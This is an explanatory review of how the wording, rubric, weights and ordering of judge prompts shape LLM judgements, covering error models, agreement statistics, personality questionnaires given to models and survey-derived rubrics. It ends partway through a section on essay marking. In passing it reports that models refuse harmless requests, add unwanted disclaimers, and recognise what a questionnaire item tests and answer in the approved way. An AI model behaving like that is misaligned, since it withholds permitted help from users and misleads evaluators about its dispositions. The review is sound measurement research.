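# How the wording of evaluation prompts carries their authors' assumptions into LLM judgements, and whether expert co-design and prompt randomisation help

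## How a prompt author's assumptions can enter a model's judgement

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to continue any text it receives. An LLM judge is an LLM that is given a text to assess and a set of instructions, and returns a score, a grade or a preference between two texts. Companies use LLM judges to compare chatbots and to check new versions before release. Researchers use them to turn documents into data. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) list business plans, investor pitches and corporate disclosures among the documents that management scholars now score with LLMs. LLM judges appeal to users because they work faster than a team of trained human markers and cost far less.

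The judge prompt is the full set of instructions given to the judging model. The prompt author is the person, team or sometimes model that writes those instructions, not the writer of the text being judged. The prompt author decides which qualities matter, how to describe them, what order to put them in and what scale to use. Another equally competent author might have chosen differently and obtained different scores for the same texts. An evaluation has an embedded author bias when its results shift systematically because of the author's own view of what counts and how to say it. This bias can also arise when a model answers a psychology questionnaire, because somebody chose and phrased the items.

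Evaluators have tried three main remedies: writing the prompt with subject experts, averaging over several paraphrases of it, and shuffling the order of its parts between runs (a run is one call to the model, on one text, with one version of the prompt). These remedies address different parts of the problem, which is easiest to see by examining the parts of a prompt separately.

### The parts of a judge prompt

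Suppose a housing charity has a chatbot that answers tenants' questions, and an employee writes this prompt to mark the replies:

> You are an experienced adviser at a housing charity. Read the tenant's question and the chatbot's reply, and rate how helpful the reply is.
>
> Accuracy: the reply states the law correctly. This counts double.
>
> Completeness: the reply covers every option open to the tenant.
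>
> Tone: the reply is warm and professional.
>
> 5 = correct, complete and warm
>
> 3 = correct, but leaves out an option or sounds curt
>
> 1 = wrong or rude
>
> Return only a whole number from 1 to 5.

The first sentence of the prompt gives the model a role, and the second gives it a task. The criteria are accuracy, completeness and tone, and the lines beginning with a number are score descriptions. Together, the criteria and score descriptions form the rubric, which *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) defines as a way of turning implicit judgements of quality into explicit, reproducible ones. The last line sets the output format. The prompt also presents everything in a particular order, with accuracy before tone and 5 before 1, though prompt authors rarely think of the order as a decision.

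*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) had 17 models score news summaries using prompts typical of real use. Each prompt gave the model a one-line role ("a careful evaluator of news summaries"), the source article and one criterion, and asked for a single number from 1 ("very poor") to 5 ("excellent"). The prompts didn't define 2, 3 or 4, so each model had to interpret those scores for itself.

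The charity employee's assumptions enter the judgement first through what the employee left out of the rubric. It does not reward plain language, so a reply that a tenant with little English could follow scores no higher than one full of statute numbers. Nor does it reward telling the tenant to see a solicitor. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026), on rubrics for legal work, states that an evaluator cannot apply a criterion that its rubric lacks. A capable model may sometimes add a missing criterion unprompted, but not necessarily the one the author would have wanted. Camuffo and colleagues warn that where a rubric is vague, models fall back on surface features such as fluency or promotional language.

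A criterion's wording matters too. "Warm and professional" describes a manner that some tenants would find patronising. "Every option open to the tenant" favours long replies, while "the options most likely to work", also a reasonable reading of completeness, would have favoured shorter ones.

The weights that a prompt's author gives to criteria can also change the judgement. In a typical scheme, such as the one in the software framework *Autorubric* (2026), a criterion scores 1 if the text meets it and 0 if it does not, and its weight sets how much that score contributes to the total. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows how much weights can matter with a small example about getting to campus. One reply names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while the other picks a single option and stays within twelve words. If the two criteria that the longer reply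 meets have a weight of 0.35 each and the other two have 0.15 each, the longer reply wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, it loses by the same margin, although no criterion score has changed.

An author who leaves the weights for the criteria out of a prompt in effect lets the model choose them, so the omission does not make the prompt neutral. Pan and colleagues gave six models a bare list showing which of two replies had won each of five criteria, and told them to withhold a verdict whenever each reply had won something. The models still named a winner in between 9% and 81% of 1,345 such conflicts. In 577 cases a model favoured the same reply in both orders, and it was always the reply that had won more criteria, even though the instructions expressly banned deciding by majority. Models using extended reasoning almost stopped doing this, with 2 violations in 9,720 judgements.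 But reasoning cannot supply a weight that nobody specified. When the researchers gave GPT-6.1-sol the actual replies and no rule for trade-offs, it picked a winner without stating the trade-off behind the choice in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

The score descriptions also carry assumptions, and in the charity's prompt these conflict with the other instructions. The prompt gives accuracy double weight, but a reply that is "wrong or rude" scores 1, which makes rudeness as serious as a legal error. Similarly, a curt reply gets the same score of 3 as one that omits an option. The employee may not have intended either result. Experiments with shuffled prompts show that listing the scores from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5 sometimes changes the judgement, although it should make no difference.

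### What counts as good, and how one says it

Some of these choices determine what the evaluation measures, while others affect only how the prompt expresses it. The quality an evaluation is meant to measure is called its construct, which here is the helpfulness of housing advice. Deleting the tone criterion changes the construct, because a brusque but correct reply now deserves full marks. Replacing "rate how helpful the reply is" with "give the reply a score for helpfulness" changes only the wording. A rough test is whether two people who agree on what good advice looks like would accept both versions as requests for the same judgement.

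In *LLJ Cards*, a documentation scheme for LLM judges, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) separate the concept being evaluated from the criteria that stand in for it. They want evaluators to answer two questions about the criteria: "What do the criteria miss?" and "Whose values do they embed?" Camuffo and colleagues treat construct specification as a source of unwanted variation separate from what they call interface effects, meaning the effects of prompt wording, layout and position.

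Survey researchers encountered this problem decades before language models existed. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from January 2003, when 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule. Support was 43% when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. That is close to a change of construct, since respondents to the longer question also had to weigh casualties. In a 2005 survey, by contrast, Pew described the same policy in different words. It found that 51% favoured letting doctors give terminally ill patients "the means to end their lives", while 44% favoured letting doctors assist them "in committing suicide". The line between construct and wording is real but not sharp, since one could argue that even here the word "suicide" adds a moral claim.

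Two more survey findings have counterparts in judge prompts. People tend to answer True, Agree or Yes rather than False, Disagree or No whatever the question, a tendency called acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* finds that it can distort estimates of how many people hold a belief. Earlier questions also affect answers to later ones. In December 2008, 88% of Pew's respondents were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country if they had just rated George W. Bush's performance, compared with 78% if they had not. Pew's standard practice is to randomise the order for each respondent, which it acknowledges spreads the bias around without eliminating it. For graded scales, where a random order would confuse people, Pew reverses the scale for half the sample.

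Language models are open to the same influences because their scores depend on the exact text of the prompt. A model breaks its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. If the prompt calls for a number, the score is the number token this calculation produces. Different phrasing gives the model a different sequence of tokens, which slightly changes the probabilities. The score stays the same if "4" is far more probable than "3", but if the two are close, a synonym or a line break can change it.

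Researchers disagree about how far one can reword a prompt before it becomes a different measuring instrument. The stability tests in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) allow typing errors, extra line breaks and the occasional synonym, but the paper treats a fully rephrased sentence or a reordered rubric as a new instrument that needs its own tests. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, allows wordings to vary more, as long as the rubric, the inserted material, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring method stay the same. Messing's rule is more useful for measuring how much a prompt author's phrasing matters, because two authors with the same rubric in mind will differ by more than a synonym. Researchers who use it still need to check that each wording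 keeps those elements the same. In a multiple-choice test that Messing analysed, four phrasings together accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average result. A fifth phrasing had dropped the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off before the answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

### A simple error model

A little algebra makes the difference between construct and wording precise. Write the score that a judge gives to text *i* in one run as

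score = T + A + W + O + e

T is the true quality of the text on the construct that users of the result care about. A is the error from assumptions that every version of the prompt shares, such as a missing criterion or a lopsided weight. W is the error from this wording, O is the error from this order, and e is the noise that varies between runs of the same prompt.

Now take P paraphrases and Q orders, run every paraphrase in every order, and average the P × Q scores. Each paraphrase contributes one value of W, which recurs in all its Q runs, so the average contains the mean of P separate wording errors. The variance of a mean of P independent quantities is the variance of one of them divided by P. By the same reasoning the order term shrinks by a factor of Q, and the noise, fresh in every run, by P × Q. A is the same number in every run, and the average of a constant is that constant. The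 expected squared error is therefore

A² + Var(W)/P + Var(O)/Q + Var(e)/(P × Q)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the shared assumptions raise scores by half a point on the five-point scale (A = 0.5), and that the variances are 0.36 for wording, 0.16 for order and 0.04 for noise. The root-mean-square error, the typical size of an error in points, is then as follows.

| Design | Runs per text | Expected squared error | Root-mean-square error |
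|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one run | 1 | 0.25 + 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.81 | 0.90 |
| The same prompt, repeated | 25 | 0.25 + 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.0016 ≈ 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Five paraphrases, one order | 5 | 0.25 + 0.072 + 0.16 + 0.008 = 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Five paraphrases × five orders | 25 | 0.25 + 0.072 + 0.032 + 0.0016 ≈ 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Unlimited paraphrases and orders | no limit | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Repeating one prompt twenty-five times barely reduces the error. Spreading those runs over different wordings and orders removes a third of the error. Further variation helps little, because paraphrasing cannot bring the error below 0.5. Only changing the rubric's content can change A. This is the reason to involve experts, though they have assumptions too and could make A larger.

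The formula assumes that the three varying terms are independent of one another and average zero over all the wordings and orders that might have come up. If every acceptable wording biases the judgement in the same direction, that shared bias belongs in A. The formula also assumes that the paraphrases are independent draws, which is doubtful when one model rewrites one seed prompt five times. If the wording errors of the five paraphrases correlate at 0.5, the wording term falls only from 0.36 to 0.216, and the five-by-five design has an error of 0.71 instead of 0.60. Finally, the formula assumes that the effects of wording and order add together. If the effect of an order depends on the phrasing around it, the formula needs a further term, which also shrinks as the grid grows.

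Messing's framework, total evaluation error, has the same structure with more terms, including the choice of judge model and the sample of texts. Its results are a reason not to rely too heavily on the invented variances. On 141 items from a safety benchmark, the choice of judge model accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, while the wording of the prompt by itself accounted for less than 0.5%. A further 12.4% came from wordings that affected some judge models differently from others. An evaluator with similar results should add judge models before adding paraphrases. Messing's treatment of the constant term also matches the algebra, since a toxicity benchmark that leaves out coded hate speech will give precise but incomplete estimates.

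So far A has been the same for every text, so it cancels when two scores are compared and does not affect the ranking. It can still change which texts pass, since an A of 0.5 lifts a reply worth 3.5 to a pass mark of 4. But many assumptions favour some texts over others. Suppose the demand for "every option" adds 0.5 to a long reply whose true quality is 3.4 and takes 0.1 from a short one worth 3.7. The long reply now leads by 3.9 to 3.6, and more paraphrases would only make the evaluator surer of the wrong order. The same distinction applies to W and O. A phrasing that lowers every score by half a point leaves the ranking intact if the evaluator uses one prompt for all the texts, but a phrasing that penalises only informal writing can change it. Camuffo and colleagues, drawing on work in econometrics, add that labels with 95% accuracy can still bias a study's conclusions if the remaining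 errors are correlated with the variable under study.

### Reliability, validity and measures of agreement

A measurement is reliable if it repeats and valid if it measures the intended construct. In the model's terms, a judge is reliable when W, O and e are small, so it can be perfectly reliable even when A is large.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had models choose between pairs of answers and showed each pair in both orders, so a judge with no position preference would pick the first-shown answer half the time. The small model Qwen 3 8B missed that even split by 19 percentage points, the worst of the 21 judges in the study. It still scored 0.992 out of 1 for agreeing with itself on repeated runs, a measure on which a judge that always chose the first answer would score 1.

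Evaluators report agreement in two senses. Inter-judge agreement is how far several judges, or several versions of a prompt, give the same scores. Human agreement is how far a judge's scores match those of human raters. Five statistics cover most of the evidence:

- Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, from −1 to 1.
- Kendall correlation takes all pairs of texts and compares how many pairs the two sets of scores put in the same order with how many they put in opposite orders.
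- Cohen's kappa is the agreement between two raters after a correction for luck: observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance.
- Fleiss' kappa extends the correction for chance to three or more raters.
- Krippendorff's alpha compares actual disagreement with chance disagreement for any number of raters, and on a graded scale it can treat a miss by one point as milder than a miss by three.

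Studies often need more than one measure of agreement. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), for instance, uses Fleiss' kappa for agreement among three human annotators and Cohen's kappa for agreement between their majority vote and an LLM judge.

Different statistics detect different errors. A judge that scores every text exactly one point higher than the human raters do has a Pearson and a Kendall correlation of 1 with them, but a Cohen's kappa of zero or less, because the two never give the same score. None of the five statistics can detect A when they compare versions of one prompt, since every version contains it. Comparing the model's scores with human scores can reveal it, provided the humans do not share the assumption. If the charity's employee gives two colleagues the same rubric and they agree with the model, the colleagues and the model may all be overlooking plain language.

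### Why repeating one prompt cannot reveal dependence on its wording

People often check a judge by running it several times on the same texts. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what this misses with two hypothetical judges that each prefer candidate A half the time. The first chooses at random on every call, whatever the prompt. The second always gives the same answer under a given prompt, but half of the possible prompts make it choose A and the other half make it choose B. Repeated calls with the same prompt reveal the first judge's randomness but make the second look perfectly reliable, because its answer changes only when the prompt does.

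*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) makes this a general argument about reliability statistics. Classical test theory, the branch of psychometrics that treats a test result as a true score plus error, has statistics that can only divide up variation the data contain. If one judge marks everything under one prompt, the wording never varies, so no calculation can remove its effect from the scores. In the error model, W is then a fixed part of each text's score, and repeats differ only in e. In an early trial, Zhu had a judge mark 20 answers twice, and the scores were identical. Any judge that repeated its scores exactly would have received the same reliability coefficient of 1.000, however badly it marked.

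Other coefficients from a single round of marking are no better at measuring a judge's reliability. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against checklists of ten yes-or-no elements, with 180 usable results. Zhu had assembled the answers from known elements, so the correct ("gold") verdicts were certain. KR-20, a standard measure of internal consistency, was 0.5223 on the model's verdicts and 0.5231 on the gold ones. The 0.52 therefore reflects the set of answers rather than the judge's reliability, since a marker that makes no errors gets the same figure. In simulations, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 while the judge's error rate stayed at 4.72%.

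Zhu's alternative is to vary the phrasing on purpose. The judge scores 210 answers under each of three paraphrases of the scoring instruction, while the checklist stays fixed. Analysis of variance then splits the variation in scores into differences between answers, differences between phrasings, and a remainder. Zhu tested this on simulated judges, including one with no run noise, for which repeating the same prompt can only give a reliability of 1.000. For that judge, the design produced an average estimate of 0.177 for the phrasing variance, against a true value of 0.175, and a dependability of 0.865 for scores from a single phrasing.

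That is an average over 200 simulated studies, and results varied widely between individual studies. The standard deviation of the phrasing estimate was 0.183, larger than the quantity being estimated, and the middle 90% of dependability values ran from 0.667 to 0.988. Three phrasings are too few for a precise estimate. Zhu never ran the design on a real judge. With only one run per answer and phrasing, the design also can't separate ordinary noise from the effect of a wording that helps some answers and hurts others, which matters for rankings. Separating the two requires repeated runs of each combination.

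Feng and colleagues collected such data from real judges. For 40 items, they tried each of 48 prompts with the candidates in both orders and made four calls for each combination. They also varied the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is and which many evaluators set to zero for consistency. When they lowered it from 1 to 0 for the model Qwen3.6-27B, their measure of disagreement between repeated calls dropped from 0.354 to 0.006, but their estimate of the variation due to wording rose nearly fivefold, from 0.011 to 0.054. The judge had become more repeatable but also more dependent on its prompt, and an evaluator who had only repeated one prompt would not have detected that dependence.

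Varying the phrasing does not change A, because the checklist stays fixed. Comparison with gold verdicts exposed a constant lean in Zhu's data. The judge accepted 10.4% of the elements that an answer lacked and rejected only 0.1% of those it contained. This looks like acquiescence in a survey, although Zhu does not test that explanation. With science checklists, one can write answers whose correct verdicts are known in advance. For the warmth or helpfulness of housing advice, somebody has to decide the correct verdict, and that person also brings assumptions.

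## Questionnaires and criteria taken from the research literature

Evaluators can take criteria from the research literature instead of inventing their own. Psychologists have spent decades refining questionnaires about personality and values, and survey articles record what specialists in a field think important. This material has usually had more scrutiny than a homemade prompt, but its authors wrote it for other respondents or purposes, and it still carries their assumptions.

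### What a personality questionnaire assumes

The Big Five Inventory (BFI-44) has 44 short descriptions that complete the phrase "I see myself as someone who...". Respondents rate each one from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), and the averages give scores for five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40) similarly measures ten values, such as security and power. Researchers put these items into prompts and score a model's answers as they would a person's.

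Questionnaires of this kind rely on the respondent having a lasting trait that also shows in their behaviour elsewhere. The scoring treats agreeing with a statement as equivalent to disagreeing with its opposite, which assumes that both are equally easy. It also assumes that respondents describe themselves rather than work out what an item tests and give a suitable answer. People break all of these assumptions to some extent, and psychologists have methods to limit the resulting errors, but they developed those methods using human respondents.

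*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) defends the practice. It argues that a test is good enough if its scores are reliable and relate to other measures as theory predicts, even if the items don't group into the five traits as they do in people. The paper also examines the grouping, "with great caution", and reports that fewer than 45% of items matched the expected trait for two of its models, Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. It expresses the hope that others will develop tests specifically for language models.

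### One item and its reverse

Two of the BFI-44's extraversion items are "is talkative" and "tends to be quiet". The second is reverse-keyed, which means that agreement counts against the trait, so the scorer subtracts the answer from 6 before averaging. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, give formulas that separate the trait from a general lean towards one end of the scale. If F is the average answer to the forward items and R the average raw answer to the reversed ones, then on a five-point scale

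trait = 3 + (F − R)/2

lean = (F + R)/2 − 3

Four invented respondents show how this works.

| Respondent | "is talkative" | "tends to be quiet" | Trait | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkative person | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Quiet person | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Model that agrees with both | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Model that disagrees with both | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

If a model agrees with both "is talkative" and "tends to be quiet", an evaluator needs both items to see the contradiction. An evaluator who used only the first would call the model an extravert, and one who used only the second would call it an introvert.

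Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) used this check on a 50-item personality test in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. They subtracted the average recoded score on reversed items from the average score on forward items. The typical difference was close to zero among about a million people who had taken the test online. It was 0.6 points for GPT-4, which was not statistically significant, and 1.5 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. This difference is twice the lean in the formula above, so 1.5 points means that each answer had moved about three-quarters of a point towards agreement.

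Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found an effect in the opposite direction. Braun gave five models classification questions about legal texts from nine datasets, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish, and worded each question in five ways. The neutral version offered two labels, such as "valid" and "void". The others were a plain yes/no question ("Is this clause valid?") and versions beginning "Do you agree", "Don't you agree" and "Do you disagree". Acquiescence would have increased the number of answers equivalent to "valid", but in English that number fell for every model. GPT-4o chose the second label for 1,265 of 3,394 neutral questions but answered "no" to 2,145 of the same questions in yes/no form. German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

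Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no", whether it signals agreement or disagreement. The counts for the "Do you disagree" version, where "no" means that the clause is valid, do not support this well. GPT-4o had chosen the first label 2,129 times under the neutral wording, so if it were consistent it would have said "no" equally often here, but it did so only 1,476 times. The other four models also fell short. In English, then, the models became less willing to endorse the proposed statement under all four wordings, which looks more like a tendency to disagree with statements, the reverse of acquiescence, than a preference for "no". Braun tried only one prompt for each version, so another phrasing might have changed the result.

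The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. Sühr and colleagues asked models about themselves on a graded scale, while Braun asked newer models about documents and allowed two answers. The direction of the bias also seems to depend on the model. Meyer and colleagues gave personality and risk questionnaires to 56 models and found that some leaned towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports the same for yes/no logic questions, where some models strongly favoured "yes" and others "no". An earlier test of nine models, *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), found no consistent human-like pattern either, though Braun objects that its acquiescence questions used ambiguous phrases such as "wouldn't you say". Applying the same correction for agreement to every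 model would therefore make some models' scores less accurate.

The lean affects people's answers much less than models'. Meyer and colleagues compared 20,993 people with their 56 models on a 300-item personality test. People who agreed with the forward neuroticism items tended to disagree with the reversed ones, giving a correlation of −0.82. Across models the correlation was +0.68, because models that rated one set highly usually rated the other highly too. Over the five traits, the lean accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models but only 9% to 16% of those between people. Five of the 56 models gave the same number to every item. Commercial models such as Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 leaned less than open-weight ones, though still more than the average person.

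The lean can also make a poor instrument look reliable. Meyer and colleagues examined 29 scales and tasks with different shares of reversed items. Where nearly all the items were worded in the same direction, the models' answers had a Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of consistency across items, of 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, consistency fell to about zero. The correlation between the share of reversed items and consistency was −0.95 for the models, compared with −0.41 for people. Whoever selects the items can therefore produce both a personality and a high reliability figure for it. Reversing the answer scale for every item did not solve the problem. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing it for half the items, which would resemble Pew's practice with survey respondents, but they have not tried it.

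### Items that reveal what they test

Reversed items cannot detect a respondent that answers consistently because it recognises the trait being measured. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) studied this in eight open models by comparing questionnaires with a measure closer to ordinary use. They gave each model the PVQ-40, the BFI-44 and a shorter version of each, presented the answer scale in both directions, and averaged the results.

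The comparison used 104 real questions and dilemmas from chatbot users, Reddit and an advice column, each with five possible replies. In earlier work, 681 people had filled in questionnaires and rated how closely these replies matched their own thinking. A reply received a trait or value label if its ratings correlated at 0.30 or more with people's questionnaire scores for that trait or value. For example, one reply about whether to invite a girlfriend to a weekly cinema trip with a friend is labelled agreeableness, though nothing in its wording makes this obvious.

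Song and colleagues calculated the probability that a model would produce each reply, instead of asking it to choose among them. They averaged the logarithms of these probabilities over the replies with a given label, first within each scenario and then across scenarios. This gave each model a second profile, and they compared its ranking of traits or values with the ranking from the questionnaire.

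The long and short questionnaires gave similar rankings, with average correlations of 0.74 for values and 0.77 for personality. The correlations between questionnaires and reply probabilities were only 0.31 and 0.28 for values, and 0.26 and 0.11 for personality. Questionnaire answers also clustered by construct. An item's construct explained about half of the variation in scores on the PVQ-40 and BFI-44, against 23% and 9% expected by chance, but no more than chance for reply probabilities.

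Song and colleagues tested whether models could identify what an item measured by showing them one item and one construct definition at a time and asking whether the two matched. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that were right with the share of true matches found, and equals 1 for perfect recognition. The average F1 was between 0.69 and 0.83 on the four questionnaires. On the scenario items, the average was 0.09, and individual models scored between 0.05 and 0.11.

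Part of this gap may come from the recognition prompts. For BFI items, the models had to say whether the item measured the construct, "including reverse-scored items", but for scenarios they had to say whether the item "primarily" measured it. That is a stricter test, especially as a reply could have several labels. A check without those prompts still found a large difference, with a program that compares texts by meaning matching 77% to 81% of questionnaire items to the right construct but only 11% to 26% of scenario replies. People might struggle with the scenarios too, since the labels come from correlations rather than from the content of the replies.

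Models may recognise what an item measures without using that knowledge to answer it, so Song and colleagues rewrote all 84 PVQ-40 and BFI-44 items to make the construct less obvious. "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On the BFI-44, the share of variation explained by the trait fell from 49% to 24%, with a drop in all eight models. On the PVQ-40 it fell from 53% to 43%, but only five of the eight models showed a drop, which could be chance. The new items were also narrower. "Tends to be quiet" became an item about sharing a long car ride without needing to fill the silence, and some of the lost consistency may reflect the items describing specific situations that have little in common. After the rewrite, the average F1 for recognising the construct was still 0.63 for values and 0.68 for personality.

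Some of the consistency in the values results may come from training models to follow instructions. Song and colleagues compared four base models with the versions their developers had trained in this way. Training raised the share of variation explained by the value from 42% to 61% on the original PVQ-40 items, but made almost no difference on the disguised items. This fits the idea that trained models recognise a value and respond in the approved way, although four pairs is a small sample and the BFI-44 showed no such pattern.

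The scenario method could hide a real disposition, because the probability a model assigns to a reply depends on the reply's style and length as well as the attitude it expresses. The gap between the two methods remained after an adjustment for length. People's questionnaire scores also predicted which replies they identified with, so the scenarios and questionnaires are related. But people were judging the attitude in a reply, whereas a model's probability also reflects how it would have phrased the point. The results are better evidence that questionnaire scores don't transfer to conversation than that the models have no dispositions.

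Questionnaires can also make a model seem better at imitating people than it is. When Song and colleagues told models to answer as a man, a young person or a left-winger, the PVQ-40 scores shifted much as they differ among real Europeans, with an average similarity of 0.60 on a scale from −1 to 1. For reply probabilities, the similarity was −0.03. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them complete work-psychology questionnaires. The best model scored 0.81 for overall resemblance to the human data. A statistical formula fitted to data from other employees, with no language model, scored 0.82, and the employees' real answers scored 0.89.

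### A questionnaire written for language models

These failures might only show that human traits are the wrong ones to test for in a model. Meyer and colleagues point to items such as "I like to go to parties", which presuppose a body and a social life. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) found that models refused nearly half the questions on human self-assessment tests, and used GPT-4 to expand 71 human items into a much larger set of everyday situations. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) likewise argues that the method may be at fault when human trait patterns fail to appear, since some scenario-based tests have produced more coherent results.

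In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested that explanation by replacing the human traits with things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Contreras wrote 300 items about these behaviours and gave each item 30 times to 25 models. The answers to the 240 direct rating items formed five stable groups: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The questionnaire's internal consistency was excellent by the usual standards, with an alpha of at least 0.93 for every group.

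Contreras then collected 2,500 replies from the same models to ordinary requests. Three LLM judges rated them all, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The people and the judges agreed moderately about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51. The models' descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40. People rated guardedness more reliably than any other quality, yet its correlation with self-description was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded. The individual correlations are imprecise because there were only 25 models, and all the replies came from 20 prompts, but the low average makes a strong link unlikely.

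Changing the question format did not fix the self-reports. Sixty of the 300 items were scenarios with four options, and the models' ranking on these was unrelated to their ranking on the direct items for the same qualities (an average correlation of −0.07). The questionnaire also had the problem of one-sided items, because few reversed items for boldness and verbosity were kept after selection.

Models' descriptions of their own responsiveness (roughly, how far they adapt to and engage with the user) correlated at 0.53 with LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. The difference was just significant (p = 0.04) in a single test, so it needs repeating. If it holds, an evaluator who checked a questionnaire only against LLM judges would think it valid when human ratings would not support that.

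### Rubrics mined from survey articles

The research literature can also supply criteria for judging a text, which need no assumptions about the model's personality. In *RESEARCHQA*, Yifei, Chang and colleagues (2025) used survey articles, which review the published work on a topic, to build rubrics for answers to research questions. They identified the 20 most cited journals and conferences in each field, collected about 54,000 surveys, and used GPT-4.1-mini to turn sections of them into questions, reference answers and rubric items. The dataset has 21,400 questions and 160,000 rubric items across 75 fields. One item checks whether an answer mentions the limitations of CT scans of the colon in detecting small polyps, which a judge given only a general instruction to rate helpfulness would probably not look for.

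Thirty-one specialists, mostly doctoral students, assessed a sample and thought 87% of the rubric items deserved at least a sentence in an answer. They also compared pairs of answers, as did LLM judges with and without the rubrics. Without a rubric, the judge compared each pair in both orders and chose the better answer each time. With a rubric, it also scored how fully each answer covered each item, from 0 to 4. Yifei and colleagues added up these scores and gave an answer 4 more points for each order in which the judge had preferred it. A rubric of eight items can thus contribute up to 32 points and the overall preference up to 8.

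The specialists agreed with one another 84% of the time. The best judge, GPT-4.1-mini, fell 12.7 percentage points short of that without rubrics and 9.6 points short with them. The rubrics therefore closed about a quarter of the gap, which is a modest improvement in agreement with the specialists, not just in consistency. The evidence comes largely from computing, since most of the specialists worked on language processing or computer vision, while the rubrics also cover medicine and the humanities.

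The rubrics that worked best were hybrids, drawn only partly from the literature. About 61% of their items came from surveys, and GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rest from the question alone. The model's own assumptions about what makes a good answer therefore shaped the criteria before it began judging.

Yifei and colleagues tested two ways in which the source surveys might distort scores. Systems often cited work published after the survey, which could have lowered their scores if the rubric reflected only older knowledge. Coverage scores for answers with such citations stayed within about 1.3% of those for answers without them. Some systems had found the survey behind the rubric, but this raised scores by only about 1.1% on average. Neither test shows whether the criteria themselves are still current. The design suggests that, under a rubric from a 2018 survey, an answer could earn credit for describing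 a method that specialists have since abandoned and none for describing its replacement, though Yifei and colleagues did not measure this.

The choice of surveys and questions probably carries further assumptions, though this is also an inference. Frequently cited venues favour established topics and approaches. Yifei and colleagues could use only articles they could download in full, about 134,000 of the 615,000 they found. They also removed questions on which experts seemed likely to disagree, because answers to them are hard to score. A system that does well on the remaining questions may still handle disputed ones badly. They also left out survey sections with words such as "limitation", "discussion" or "future" in the title, which may help to explain why only 2.7% of rubric items concern limitations.

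The scoring also favours completeness, as does the demand for "every option" in the housing prompt. When Yifei and colleagues removed a 250-word guideline, the leading system's answers grew from an average of 267 words to 1,431, and its coverage rose from 76% to 85%. Items that require a particular citation also favour that paper over others, since an answer that supports the same point with an equally good one would fail the item.

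A rubric drawn from a single paper depends even more on the choices its authors made. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had a model read a published study, describe the problem it addressed, and list the features that any good research plan for that problem must have. Machine-learning experts approved 84% of the resulting rubrics. In one published example, the task is to improve the instructions that tell language models how to use software tools. Half of the ten criteria repeat requirements in the task. The others include imitating how people learn by trial and error, and deciding when to stop revising by comparing successive versions of the instructions. A plan could be sound without doing either. These two criteria appear to come from the original study's solution, and a judge using them would mark down a researcher who proposed a different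 one.

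## Essay marking: what a rubric rewards and which instructions move the marks

A rubric for school essays also fixes in advance which merits earn marks. People mark with such rubrics too, so researchers can study how a rubric affects total marks without using an LLM as the marker. Park and Han (2026) did this in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* with 30 Korean argumentative essays. School students wrote six, and four LLMs (GPT-4o, Solar, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1) wrote six each, under instructions to write at elementary-, middle- or high-school level. Three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature marked every essay out of 100. The LLM essays averaged 71.79 and the students' essays 53.44.

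### Where the 18 points came from

The rubric has 16 criteria, with 40 points for content, 10 for organisation and 50 for expression. The table gives the average marks on the five criteria that added most to the LLMs' lead and the three that reduced it most, with differences calculated before rounding.

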